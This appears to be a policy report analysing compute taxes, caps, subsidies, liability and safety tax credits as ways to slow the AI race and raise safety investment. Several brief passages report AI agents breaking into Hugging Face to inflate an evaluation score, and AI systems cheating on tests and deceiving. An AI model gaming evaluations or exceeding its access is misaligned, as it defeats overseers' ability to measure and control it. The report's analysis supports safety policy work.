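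Release dates are the easiest to control, because releases are public. A fixed testing period before release would have stopped the developer in the earlier example from skipping its tests to gain two months. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Elon Musk, whose company develops the Grok models, thought research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That would help against criminals who misuse a product, but not with accidents inside a laboratory. A rule about release dates would not have prevented the July 2026 incident reported in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation.

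A compute tax is a natural first option for slowing a race, because officials can measure compute and because it affects what happens inside the laboratory as well as what comes out of it. But developers also need compute to make their systems safe.

### How compute becomes performance and safety

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, added safety to a contest model like the one in the previous section. Each developer buys compute at a price r per unit. It uses an amount Xp to improve performance and an amount Xs to improve safety. Performance p and safety s are

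p = B × Xp^β

s = A × Xs^α × p^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive the developer is at each task. The exponents α and β, called elasticities, measure how much extra compute improves the results. If β is 0.5, doubling performance takes four times as much compute. The exponent θ is the trade-off between safety and performance. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves safety unless the developer adds safety compute to compensate. If θ is 0, more capable systems are no harder to make safe. θ could even be negative in a market where only safe products perform well, and Jensen and colleagues suggest self-driving cars as an example.

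The performance formula is well supported, since many experiments have found that AI performance rises with compute in roughly this way. There is much less evidence for the safety formula, and that evidence comes from a few tests of language models.

A developer's chance of winning, q, is its share of the total performance. The odds against it causing a disaster are s to 1, so the probability that it causes none is s/(1 + s), or 80 per cent when s is 4. Jensen and colleagues consider two cases. In one, any developer can cause a disaster, so two developers that are each 80 per cent safe have a 64 per cent chance of a safe outcome. In the other, only the winner can cause one.

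The winner receives a prize of 1 if there is no disaster. If there is a disaster, nobody receives the prize and each developer loses d. When any developer can cause a disaster, a developer therefore expects

σq − (1 − σ)d − r(Xs + Xp)

where σ is the probability that nobody causes one. A developer has some reason to spend on safety, because a disaster would cost it the prize as well as d. It ignores the cost to its rivals and the public, which is the racing externality. Jensen and colleagues used a computer to find the spending levels at which no developer could gain by changing its own plans.

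### When a compute tax makes AI safer

Suppose a tax doubles the price of compute. What a developer will spend depends mainly on the prize, so it buys about half as much as before. Its safety team has less to work with, but its models are also less capable and therefore easier to make safe, if θ is positive. Substituting the first formula into the second shows which effect is larger:

s = (A/B^θ) × Xs^α × Xp^(−θβ)

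If the developer halves both uses of compute, s changes by a factor of (1/2)^(α − θβ). This is an improvement only if θβ is greater than α, or in other words if

θ > α/β

Claim 1 of the paper is that, when developers are identical, a higher price for compute makes a safe outcome more likely if θ exceeds the ratio of the two elasticities and less likely if θ is below it. The paper's introduction states the condition the other way round, but the equations support this version. If both elasticities are 0.5, θ has to be above 1 for a higher price to make a safe outcome more likely. The table shows what happens in that case if two developers halve both uses of compute. In the full model, they would also adjust the split between the two uses.

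| Trade-off θ | Odds of a developer avoiding disaster | Chance that one developer is safe | Chance that both are safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tax | 4 to 1 | 80% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 3.4 to 1 | 77% | 59% |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% | 64% |
| 2 | 5.7 to 1 | 85% | 72% |

The condition can also be explained in terms of compute. With elasticities of 0.5, a 1 per cent gain in performance takes about 2 per cent more performance compute, and keeping the model as safe as before takes about 2θ per cent more safety compute. If θ is above 1, a developer has to devote a growing share of its compute to safety to maintain the same level of safety, and a tax that slows every developer makes the outcome safer. If θ is below 1, the tax reduces testing and monitoring faster than it reduces danger.

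Nobody has measured θ for frontier systems. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates as language models grew, and they take it as a sign that cheaper compute could make AI safer. But that experiment was on chatbots, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that current models are capable of significant deception, cheating and cyberattacks, while the models of 2023 were not. If he is right, safety has become harder as performance has risen, which suggests that θ is positive but doesn't show that it is above 1.

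A tax on performance compute alone would avoid the problem. It would lower performance without requiring a cut in safety compute, and safety would improve whenever θ was positive. Unfortunately, the same chips are used for both, so a developer would have a strong incentive to describe its performance work as safety work.

### Subsidies and the size of the lead

A government could instead charge developers different prices, for example by subsidising compute for some of them. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy to one developer can bring the chance of a safe outcome as close to 100 per cent as the government likes. The subsidised developer's rivals can no longer compete, so it spends its cheap compute on safety. But unless θ is low, smaller subsidies make a safe outcome less likely. In a plain-language summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen explains that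 safety can be especially bad when one developer has only a small lead, because the others may cut corners to catch up.

If the government can afford only a modest subsidy, the best recipient depends on θ. In one set of calculations, one developer is twice as productive as the other and the subsidy halves the recipient's price of compute. When θ is very high, the safest policy is to subsidise nobody. When it is moderately high, the safest policy is to subsidise the more productive developer, which widens its lead and takes some pressure off it. When θ is low and either developer can cause a disaster, subsidising the weaker one is better than subsidising the stronger one, because a wider gap would push the weaker one to cut corners.

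Subsidising the more careful developer can backfire. Suppose only the winner can cause a disaster and one developer wrongly believes that safety is easy. The government should help the more careful rival if that mistake is extreme, but helping the careless developer can be safer if the mistake is moderate. A careless developer that falls behind cuts corners to catch up, while a careful one in the same position holds back. Subsidising the careful developer is no more reliable if being careful means expecting a disaster to be worse. In many of the cases tested, the subsidy did more good when it went to the less careful developer.

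These findings come with important limits:

- Jensen and colleagues could not prove most of their claims algebraically. They checked them on a computer at a finite number of test points, and describe them as robust observations about the model rather than strict mathematical results.
- The model has a single period, so it has no calendar. A "slower" race means only that developers end up with less capable systems.
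- Developers cannot enter or leave. A heavy compute tax might drive smaller companies out and reduce the number of close rivals, but the model cannot show this.
- The prize is fixed. If the leader wants advanced AI as soon as possible for its own sake, a subsidy that frees it from competition might simply help it go faster.

Jensen concludes that changing the price of compute is not an especially promising way to improve safety, and that taxes or subsidies tied to behaviour, such as a discount for passing a safety audit, would probably work much better.

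### Taxes or caps?

A government that wants developers to use less compute can tax it or cap it. If officials knew exactly how developers would respond, they could get the same result either way. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out which is better when officials do not know.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the first unit of compute is worth 120 to developers if business prospects are good and 80 if they are poor. The two cases are equally likely, and each further unit is worth 1 less than the one before. With a tax of 40 per unit, developers will buy 80 units if prospects are good and 40 if they are poor. With a cap of 60 units instead, they will buy 60 in either case.

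If every unit does 40 of harm to other people, for instance by straining the electricity grid, the tax gives exactly the right result each time. The cap allows 20 units too few in good times and 20 too many in bad times, which costs society 200 on average. Weitzman's formula for the average advantage of a tax over a cap is

v(c − h)/(2c²)

Here v is the variance of the unpredictable part of compute's value, c is how fast the value of an extra unit falls as developers buy more, and h is how fast the harm from an extra unit rises. In the example, v is 400, c is 1 and h is 0, so the result is 200. If harm rises faster than value falls, the result is negative and a cap is better.

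The dangers people worry about with AI may rise very steeply as developers use more compute. Suppose compute does no harm up to 70 units, but using more causes a disaster costing 10,000. The table compares the benefit of three policies, measured as the value of the compute to developers minus any harm. This measure leaves out tax payments because the government receives what developers pay.

| Policy | Compute used in good times | Compute used in bad times | Average benefit to society |
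|---|---|---|---|
| Tax of 40 | 80 | 40 | −600 |
| Tax of 50 | 70 | 30 | 3,950 |
| Cap of 70 | 70 | 70 | 4,550 |

The lower tax leads to disaster half the time. The higher tax is safe but suppresses useful work when prospects are poor. The cap avoids both problems.

In reality, nobody knows where the threshold lies. Suppose it could be anywhere between 20 and 100 units, with every point equally likely. Each unit in that range adds the same chance of disaster, 1 in 80. If the disaster costs 3,200, each unit does an expected 40 of harm, and a tax of 40 is best again. If the disaster costs 10,000, each unit does an expected 125 of harm, which is more than any unit past the 20th is worth, so the best policy is a cap of 20. Uncertainty about the threshold therefore justifies a cap only if the disaster would be very costly compared with the value of the work the cap would prevent.

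Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

### What a compute cap controls

A cap on compute controls the amount of compute precisely, but the danger comes from what models can do. If the compute needed to train the same model halved every year, the government would have to halve the cap every year to keep capability where it was.

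Limits on compute may themselves encourage such discoveries. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, argue that American export restrictions on advanced chips pushed Chinese developers to use their chips more efficiently. Their example is DeepSeek, which they say matched frontier models at a fraction of the cost. They welcome this because they want smaller companies to be able to compete and AI to use less energy. But these efficiency gains also make compute limits less effective at slowing a race.

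Bornstein and Bedi propose a tradable cap on the compute used to run AI models. Companies would receive allowances and could sell any they did not need. A similar system for training could let the government fix the total amount of compute while trading determined who used it, but this would depend on how allowances were handed out. Under grandfathering, each company receives a share of its past use, say 90 per cent, so the total is fixed. Under benchmarking, which is more common in carbon markets, a company receives allowances in proportion to its current output. This rewards efficiency and gives companies less reason to move abroad, but the total rises with output, so it would do little to slow a race.

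Anthropic has proposed rules that start with compute thresholds and later replace them with capability thresholds, because it expects the compute needed for dangerous models to fall, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Capability limits target the danger more directly. However, inspectors can check compute by counting chips, and capability is much harder to measure because tests can miss abilities that nobody thought to look for.

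### Why token taxes miss training

Some proposals would tax tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and produce and that developers usually charge for. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, argue for a percentage surcharge on the price of tokens, to replace tax revenue that governments may lose if AI displaces workers. If tokens cost a customer $1 and the rate is 10 per cent, the developer owes 10 cents. The tax falls only on final consumption, so it spares business customers that use AI to provide other services.

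This design deliberately does not tax development, including training runs, which sell no tokens, and a developer's use of its own models to help build the next generation. The tax can therefore slow the race only by making the market less valuable to win. In the contest between two developers, a 10 per cent tax on everything the winner sells would cut spending on the race by 10 per cent. The real effect would be smaller, because the tax exempts some sales and customers would pay part of it through higher prices.

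Irwin and colleagues compare their proposed token tax with a tax on FLOPs, the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. They object that a developer that doubles its efficiency halves its FLOP tax, even though its product is worth as much as before. They also rate the risk to innovation as high for a FLOP tax and low for a token tax. A government that wanted to slow development would see that higher risk as an argument for the FLOP tax, since it applies to training.

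### How activity moves abroad

One advantage of a token tax over a compute tax is that it applies where the customer is, so a developer cannot avoid it by moving its data centres. Training serves no customers, so a developer can do it in any country with enough chips and electricity. Irwin and colleagues point to evidence that innovative firms tend to move to countries with lower tax rates. Carbon markets have the same problem, known as carbon leakage, and Bornstein and Bedi note that many governments hand out free allowances to limit it.

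Even if no company moved abroad, a national tax would change the balance between countries. A compute tax on American developers alone would affect the race much as subsidizing their foreign rivals would. If the rivals are slightly behind, the tax narrows the gap, and in Jensen and colleagues' model an evenly matched race is usually more dangerous.

But foreign developers may not be fully independent of American ones. *America First*, a newsletter post that discusses an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, cites researcher Gavin Leech's rough estimate of what drives such teams' progress. If the estimate is about right, the post argues, pacing American developers would probably slow open models elsewhere too. That could happen if the Chinese teams learn a good deal from American models. The argument rests on one informal estimate, and the post says it is unclear how confident Leech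 is in it.

### The calls for pacing in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies may be close to automating AI research and that capabilities could then advance faster than people can understand or control them. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but they did not call for an immediate slowdown.

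Amodei's September essay contains a more detailed plan:

1. Every frontier company gives independent evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that outsiders can check what it is doing.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting training, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well.

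The evaluators matter because companies would be tempted to break an agreement to slow down, just as they are tempted to skip safety tests. A company that can see its rivals keeping the agreement has less to fear from keeping it too.

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that American antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. Competition law might also prevent an agreement to share profits. Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September, the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI safety nonetheless urged the companies to work together to remove the risk of catastrophe from their rush to build highly capable systems.

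*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but questions whether the industry should police itself. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed to slow it. An agreement that slowed every company equally would tend to preserve the leader's position. This is a good reason for someone other than the leader to set the limits, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

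### What has followed

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk endorsed Amodei's September essay within hours, while President Trump dismissed his concerns, according to TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a set of voluntary commitments on safety practices. In December, the signatories agreed on dates for some of these commitments. For example, CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company is to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 to monitor the safety of its models. None of the listed milestones limits how fast a company may develop new models.

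On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for a federal law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the two that bear directly on pace. The first would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build its successor, except for safety work. The second would let regulators block the training or deployment of models that cross certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers the second to caps on compute and would have an expert agency set the thresholds.

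The waiting period would have more effect as AI research got faster. If a developer takes 120 days to produce each new generation and cannot begin the next until the wait is over, a 60-day wait lengthens the cycle to 180 days and cuts the pace by a third. If automation shortened the work to 30 days, the same wait would lengthen the cycle to 90 days and cut the pace by two-thirds. However fast its systems worked, a developer could not produce more than about six generations a year, whereas a compute tax sets no such limit. Because safety work is exempt, the rule also avoids much of the problem in Claim 1, where a tax takes compute away from safety as well as performance. The rule's weak point is the phrase "much more capable", because a developer could take many small steps and claim that none of them counted.

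Anthropic has put a weaker version into practice. It waits 14 days after training each new model before using it for research on the next one's capabilities, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. It has also postponed the main training run for its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, though smaller research projects continue and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic wants the law to require everyone to wait at least 60 days but voluntarily waits only 14, as one would expect given the racing externality.

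OpenAI's leaders replied within hours with their own proposal for flexible limits on how far AI could exceed human intelligence. Other critics think Amodei's plan falls short. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's strategy of leading the field to set a good example also draws its competitors into the race. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field.

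Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). In Weitzman's terms, a ban is a cap set at the point where the risk begins. It is the right choice if the harm beyond that point would be enormous and lawmakers can define the point clearly enough for a court to recognise it.

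## What would make developers invest more in safety?

A cap or a waiting period gives researchers more time to make AI safe, but developers may not use the time for that. Developers underinvest in safety because part of the benefit goes to the public and part goes to rivals who copy the work. These two causes need different remedies.

This report has no reliable recent measurement of what developers spend on safety. The legal scholars Eyal-Cohen and Arbel (2026), in *Racing to Safety*, estimate that AI companies spend tens to hundreds of times as much on more powerful systems as on safety. At ten to one, safety would get about 9 per cent of the combined total, and at a hundred to one about 1 per cent. For a scenario in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) assumes that a developer uses 5 per cent of its compute for safety research and 50 per cent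 for capability research. Companies' promises are not a reliable guide either. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of the compute it had secured so far to research on controlling AI much more capable than people, but according to Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, the team responsible got only 1 to 2 per cent.

### Two causes and two remedies

The method for detecting dangerous faults in the earlier example would save its developer and the public $40 million each, and prevent $120 million of harm when rivals copied it. Suppose the developer could also hire staff to watch for criminal misuse of its products. This would also save the developer and the public $40 million each, but rivals would gain nothing from it.

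Society benefits from the precaution if it costs up to $80 million, and from the research if it costs up to $200 million. The table shows the most the developer would pay for each.

| Policy | Precaution (worthwhile up to $80 million) | Research (worthwhile up to $200 million) |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | $40 million | $40 million |
| 50 per cent subsidy for both | $80 million | $80 million |
| 80 per cent subsidy for both | $200 million | $200 million |
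| Full liability for harm | $80 million | $80 million |
| Full liability and a 60 per cent research subsidy | $80 million | $200 million |

No single subsidy rate suits both projects. At a 50 per cent subsidy, the developer drops valuable research. Raising the rate to 80 per cent leads it to buy precautions that cost far more than they save. Like the lower subsidy, liability alone leads the developer to drop the research, because liability does not reward it for the benefit to rivals.

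Liability is one of several ways to make developers count harm to other people. A safety-conditional levy, which is lower for developers that meet a stated safety standard, applies before an accident, so it does not depend on the developer surviving one. Mandatory testing requires the precaution directly. None of these gives a developer a reason to produce knowledge that its rivals can use. A government can support that work by subsidising research, or by paying universities and public institutes to do it and publish the results. Public research avoids having to work out what companies would have done anyway, but outside researchers often lack access to the newest models and enough compute to study them.

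Arbel also suggests that developers could patent safety methods and be required to license them to everyone at modest royalties. In the example, the developer would need just over $20 million in royalties from each of its three rivals. With full liability, it would need only about $7 million from each, and the rivals would have more reason to pay because they too would be liable for the harm that the method prevents.

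A company that shares its knowledge can also gain a better reputation. Arbel's example is Volvo, which let competitors use its three-point seat belt in 1959 and became known for safety. Car buyers can see a seat belt, but very few customers can tell how well an AI developer protects its models from theft.

Customers give developers some incentive to prevent everyday errors. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancellations. These errors hurt the agencies' reputations, so the agencies will pay more for a safer model. But the supplier has to bargain over the fee and receives only part of what its safety work is worth to them. If it gets half, it will stop spending when another dollar on safety would still produce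 about $2 of benefit.

The competing agencies tend to spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from the others. Tsoy finds that a minimum safety standard raises investment, whether it applies to the supplier or the agencies, but a strict one reduces profits and could drive the supplier out of the market. The model covers errors such as toxic language and bad advice, but not catastrophes, where most of the harm would fall on people who are not customers of either business.

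### When developers underestimate the danger

Liability changes a developer's behaviour only if the developer expects to pay. Experts disagree widely about the dangers of AI. Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google so he could speak openly about them, while Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, fellow winners of computing's Turing Award, think such fears are overblown.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) study developers who are more optimistic than the public when the government cannot tell by how much. Suppose a system would earn its developer $100 million. The government expects it to do $150 million of harm to other people, but the developer privately expects $20 million. If the government charges for harm after it happens, the developer expects to make $80 million after paying for the harm, so it releases the system. It would do this even if it could pay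 for any accident in full, and limited liability makes the problem worse.

The government could instead charge the $150 million in advance, which would stop the release. Guerreiro and colleagues find that a charge for expected harm works well at this final stage. The government can set the charge at zero if the system does more good than harm, and otherwise at the full price of a licence, which amounts to a ban.

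The difficulty comes earlier, when the developer is deciding how many people should try the system first. Guerreiro and colleagues use "beta testing" to cover both limited releases and red-teaming, in which experts try to make a system misbehave. In their model, a larger test is more likely to reveal how harmful the system is, but it also exposes more people to harm. The chance of learning the answer from m testers is (m/κ)^α, where κ is the number that would settle the question for certain and α is between 0 and 1. The best number of testers is

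m = κ × (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1−α))

up to a maximum of κ. N is the population and Λ is the expected value of learning whether to release the system, per future user, divided by the net harm from each tester.

For example, let the population be 100 million, κ be 1 million, α be 0.5 and Λ be 0.01. The best test then has 250,000 people and a 50 per cent chance of giving an answer. An optimistic developer expects the test to show that the system is safe, so it values the result more. If the developer thinks Λ is 0.014, it will want 490,000 testers, even after paying a charge that reflects society's estimate of the harm to them.

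The government could correct for this with a further charge, but the right amount depends on how optimistic the developer is. If officials ask developers how optimistic they are, each has a reason to claim to be pessimistic so that it pays less. If officials charge every developer the same amount, the most optimistic will test on too many people and the most pessimistic on too few.

Guerreiro and colleagues propose a policy in two stages:

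1. The regulator either approves the system for full release or sets a maximum number of testers.
2. After the test, the regulator uses the results to approve the system or withdraw it.

In the example, the regulator would set the maximum at 250,000. Every developer in the model wants at least that many testers, so they all choose the maximum, and the regulator doesn't need to know what any of them believes. The limit works because it fixes a quantity, as a cap on compute does. It doesn't rely on payments, so it also works when developers have limited liability. A tax that took all the revenue of any developer that departed from the right number could achieve the same result, as could a large enough subsidy for choosing that number.

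Britain's financial regulator has let companies test new products on limited groups of customers since 2015, and more than 50 other regulators have copied it. Driverless cars have gone through similar trials in the United States and Germany.

The model has only one developer, so it leaves out racing. It also assumes that the regulator can estimate the danger well and that the developer cannot spend money to make its system safer. In practice, an approval rule should encourage that spending, because a system that fails the test earns nothing. But the rule applies when a system is released to the public, so it would not prevent an accident in the laboratory before then.

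### Sanctions and rewards in a race

A government can punish unsafe developers or reward safe ones. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares the two in an AI race. It uses evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whoever is doing well instead of calculating the best plan.

Pairs of developers compete for a large prize over many rounds. A safe developer pays a small cost in each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer pays nothing and moves at a higher speed s, but has probability r of a disaster in which it loses everything it has gained.

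If the prize is very large, the costs in each round hardly matter. Two safe developers share the prize, as do two unsafe developers. The unsafe pair finishes s times sooner, but each keeps its winnings only with probability 1 − r. Han and colleagues measure success per round, so the unsafe pair does better when s(1 − r) is more than 1, which means that

r < 1 − 1/s

An individual developer has a stronger reason to be unsafe. It takes the whole prize from a safe rival and half from an unsafe one, while a safe developer gets half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. Averaged over both kinds of rival, unsafe conduct wins three times as much, before allowing for speed and disasters. Safe conduct therefore spreads only if

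r > 1 − 1/(3s)

If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, these limits are about 33 and 78 per cent. When the risk of disaster is above 78 per cent, developers choose safety without encouragement. When it is below 33 per cent, unsafe development is better for the developers as a group. Between these limits, the group would do better if everyone were safe, but unsafe development spreads.

Han and colleagues then let safe developers sanction unsafe ones, for example by reporting them to the authorities or refusing to work with them. A sanction slows both the unsafe developer and the developer that imposes it. In the middle range of risk, sanctions reduce unsafe conduct even when they slow both developers equally. If sanctions are strong enough to stop an unsafe developer completely, safe developers that impose them can prevail throughout that range.

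Below 33 per cent, strong sanctions do harm if they barely hurt the developers that impose them. These developers prosper and suppress fast work that would have been better for the group, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation.

Rewards work by speeding up safe rivals. Developers that give them can outcompete unsafe ones if

r > 1 − (1 + g − k)/(3s)

where g is the speed the reward adds and k is the speed it costs the giver. Rewards help only if g is larger than k. If g is 3, k is 1.5 and s is 1.5, the limit falls from 78 to 44 per cent. Rewards do not suppress useful work when the risk is low, but few developers give them, because a safe developer does even better by accepting rewards and giving none. For most settings in the middle range, sanctions are at least as effective.

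Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when nobody knows how large the risk is, and that sanctions are better when it is clearly high, as with new aircraft and medical products. This advice depends on their model's assumption that a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. If a disaster also did other people harm worth nine times the prize, unsafe development would be better overall only at risks below about 3 per cent, instead of 33. Over-regulation would then be a much smaller concern. Rewards that speed up safe developers also do not help a government that wants the whole field to slow down.

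### Tax credits for safety research

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose a tax credit for AI safety research and tax incentives for customers who buy secure AI products. They would also take back tax benefits from unsafe developers to pay for public safety work. A tax credit reduces a company's tax bill directly, so a 25 per cent credit on $100 million of research is worth $25 million. They argue that credits can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable, which matters to legislators who fear that restrictions would help China.

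Narotzki, who reviewed an earlier paper by the same two scholars, writes that qualifying spending would include research on making systems behave as intended, protecting them from attack and explaining their decisions. Developers whose systems caused serious failures would have to repay earlier credits and could face additional taxes.

The precedent is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave American drug companies a tax credit for work on rare diseases. Arbel notes that the companies already had plenty of money and that the credit changed how they spent it. Hundreds of new drugs followed, but the Act also gave companies seven years of exclusive sales for each approved drug, so the tax credit was not solely responsible.

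In a rival plan, the *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation calls for a 25 per cent tax credit. Haykel's *The Case For AI Security Tax Incentives & How They Could Work* explains that a developer would have to spend more on qualifying research than it did the year before, publish its findings, and maintain a public plan for dealing with dangerous capabilities.

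A 25 per cent credit looks too low to work alone. It would reduce the cost of the fault-detection method from $100 million to $75 million, but the developer saves only $40 million by using the method. With full liability the developer would save $80 million, so the credit would be just enough. The incentive in Haykel's own example is even weaker. A company with $40 million of qualifying research can exempt $10 million of its income from tax, which saves it only $2.1 million at the American corporate tax rate of 21 per cent.

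American companies can already deduct research costs immediately and claim a general research credit, according to *Research and development tax rules for AI companies*, an unofficial online guide. An extra credit for safety research would give them a reason to label ordinary research as safety research. The two are often hard to tell apart. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it less likely to help criminals and also makes it a better product.

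Arbel takes this objection seriously but thinks it would be irrational for developers to divert modest safety subsidies into capability research, because they already invest as much as they want in capabilities and would damage their reputations if caught. Even if that is right, a developer could profit from the credit without diverting anything. If it already spends $1 billion on work that could plausibly count as safety research, relabeling that work would earn it $250 million. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel would rely on audits to catch this.

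Paying developers only for increases in safety spending would limit the cost of relabelling, but it would also give them an incentive to vary their spending from year to year. A developer that spent $40 million every year would never qualify, while one that alternated between $20 million and $60 million would qualify every second year with the same average spending. Measuring increases against an average of several earlier years would reduce this incentive.

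**Spending that doesn't improve safety.** A developer receives a credit for what it spends, whether or not the research achieves anything. AI safety has no equivalent of the tests drug regulators use to decide whether a medicine works. Narotzki reports that Eyal-Cohen and Arbel accept this and would start with broad categories of spending, then refine them, because waiting for perfect measures would favour capability research. Publication would at least let other researchers judge the work. A government could instead promise to buy systems that meet a safety goal, much as the United States promised to buy Covid-19 vaccines, but someone would still have to define the goal.

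**Companies without taxable profits.** A developer spending heavily to win a race may owe no tax, so it couldn't use a tax credit right away. If it had to wait five years to use a $25 million credit, and its investors required a return of 15 per cent a year, the credit would be worth about $12 million today. Haykel suggests making the credit refundable, so that the government pays the company in cash, or letting companies sell it. Refunds would make false claims more tempting, since even a company with no profits could get cash by making one.

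Making unsafe developers repay their credits would penalise the wrong companies, because a developer that never did any safety research would have no credits to repay. A developer that had received $25 million a year for four years could lose only $100 million, which is 0.1 per cent of the damage from a $100 billion accident, and the accident would probably have bankrupted it already. The additional taxes would matter more, because they would also apply to developers that had never claimed a credit.

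The threat of repayment could also discourage developers from reporting faults. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes safe harbours that encourage reporting. A company that finds a violation through systematic auditing, reports it promptly and corrects it can receive a smaller penalty or none, except in certain serious or bad-faith cases.

### Requiring a share of compute for safety

A government could require developers to give safety research a minimum share of their compute. The AI Futures Project has proposed this, and Gan notes that in 2024 a group of scientists called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Gan asks whether a developer should take the extra compute from customers or from capability research.

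If compute for safety research comes from customers, new capabilities arrive on the same dates as before, but people get less use of the current models. If it comes from capability research, the race slows down, which gives safety researchers more time but also delays better models. In Gan's model, taking compute from customers does less harm when they could use most of the compute that capability research will eventually free. When they could use little of it, taking the compute from capability research does less harm.

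Gan also finds that developers should do more of the safety work early, because knowledge gained early reduces the danger at every later step. Early safety work paid for by customers reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent in one scenario and from 25 to 14 per cent in another. These figures come from assumptions about risk, not from evidence about real systems.

Relabelling is a problem here too. Cloud companies can tell whether customers' chips are training or running a model, but telling safety research from capability research is harder.

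### Exemptions for passing a safety test

A safety-conditional levy could exempt developers whose systems score well on a safety benchmark, a standard set of tests for comparing systems. Arbel proposes a similar incentive for customers, who might get a 10 per cent tax credit on AI services with a safety certificate. This would give certified services a price advantage, so foreign developers would also have a reason to qualify. However, if every leading developer qualified, the credit would mainly make AI cheaper. That could raise the value of the market by up to a tenth, and in the two-developer contest described earlier, spending on the race would rise by the same proportion.

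If a good score on a safety test exempts a developer from the levy, the developer may find a cheaper way to get that score than making its system safer. Suppose the levy is $300 million and making the system meet the standard would cost $200 million. Training the system to do well on the test itself would cost $20 million, with a 30 per cent chance that an inspector would notice and charge the levy. Cheating would then cost $110 million on average, so the developer would cheat. To make meeting the standard cheaper than cheating, inspectors would have to catch more than 60 per cent of cheats, or the government would have to fine those it caught more than $300 million on top of the levy.

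AI systems may also cheat without being told to. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems to try to score higher on a test.

A safety score can be misleading even if the developer doesn't cheat. Arbel cites studies that found many safety benchmarks closely track general capability, so a developer can improve its safety score just by building a more powerful model. An exemption based on such a benchmark would reward the work the government wants to slow down. The largest developers would probably qualify without doing any more safety work.

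A single pass mark also doesn't reward developers for exceeding it, or for improving if they have no hope of reaching it. A levy that fell gradually as safety improved would avoid this. An auditor's assessment could determine the rate, much as an insurer's assessment of risk determines a premium. Faivre and Cen warn that corrective taxes invite gaming because they are so effective at changing behaviour, and an exemption worth hundreds of millions of dollars would give developers a strong incentive to cheat. Unpublished tests that change regularly would make cheating harder.

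Requiring tests may be better than rewarding high scores. Under the two-stage policy, tests are used to find out whether a system is dangerous, and the developer gets no tax cut for a good result. The developer would still want to pass, so the regulator would have to choose the tests and look for cheating.

### When cheaper safety makes AI riskier

The "safety tax" is the extra cost of building a safe system instead of an equally capable unsafe one, not a tax collected by a government. Jensen and colleagues note that researchers are looking for ways to reduce it. A developer with cheaper safety methods can use them to reduce risk or to build a more capable system at the level of risk it already accepts.

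Suppose each unit of capability earns a developer $100 million. The chance of an accident is p²/k, where p is capability and k measures the quality of safety methods. An accident would cost the developer $10 billion. Its expected profit in millions of dollars is

100p − 10,000p²/k

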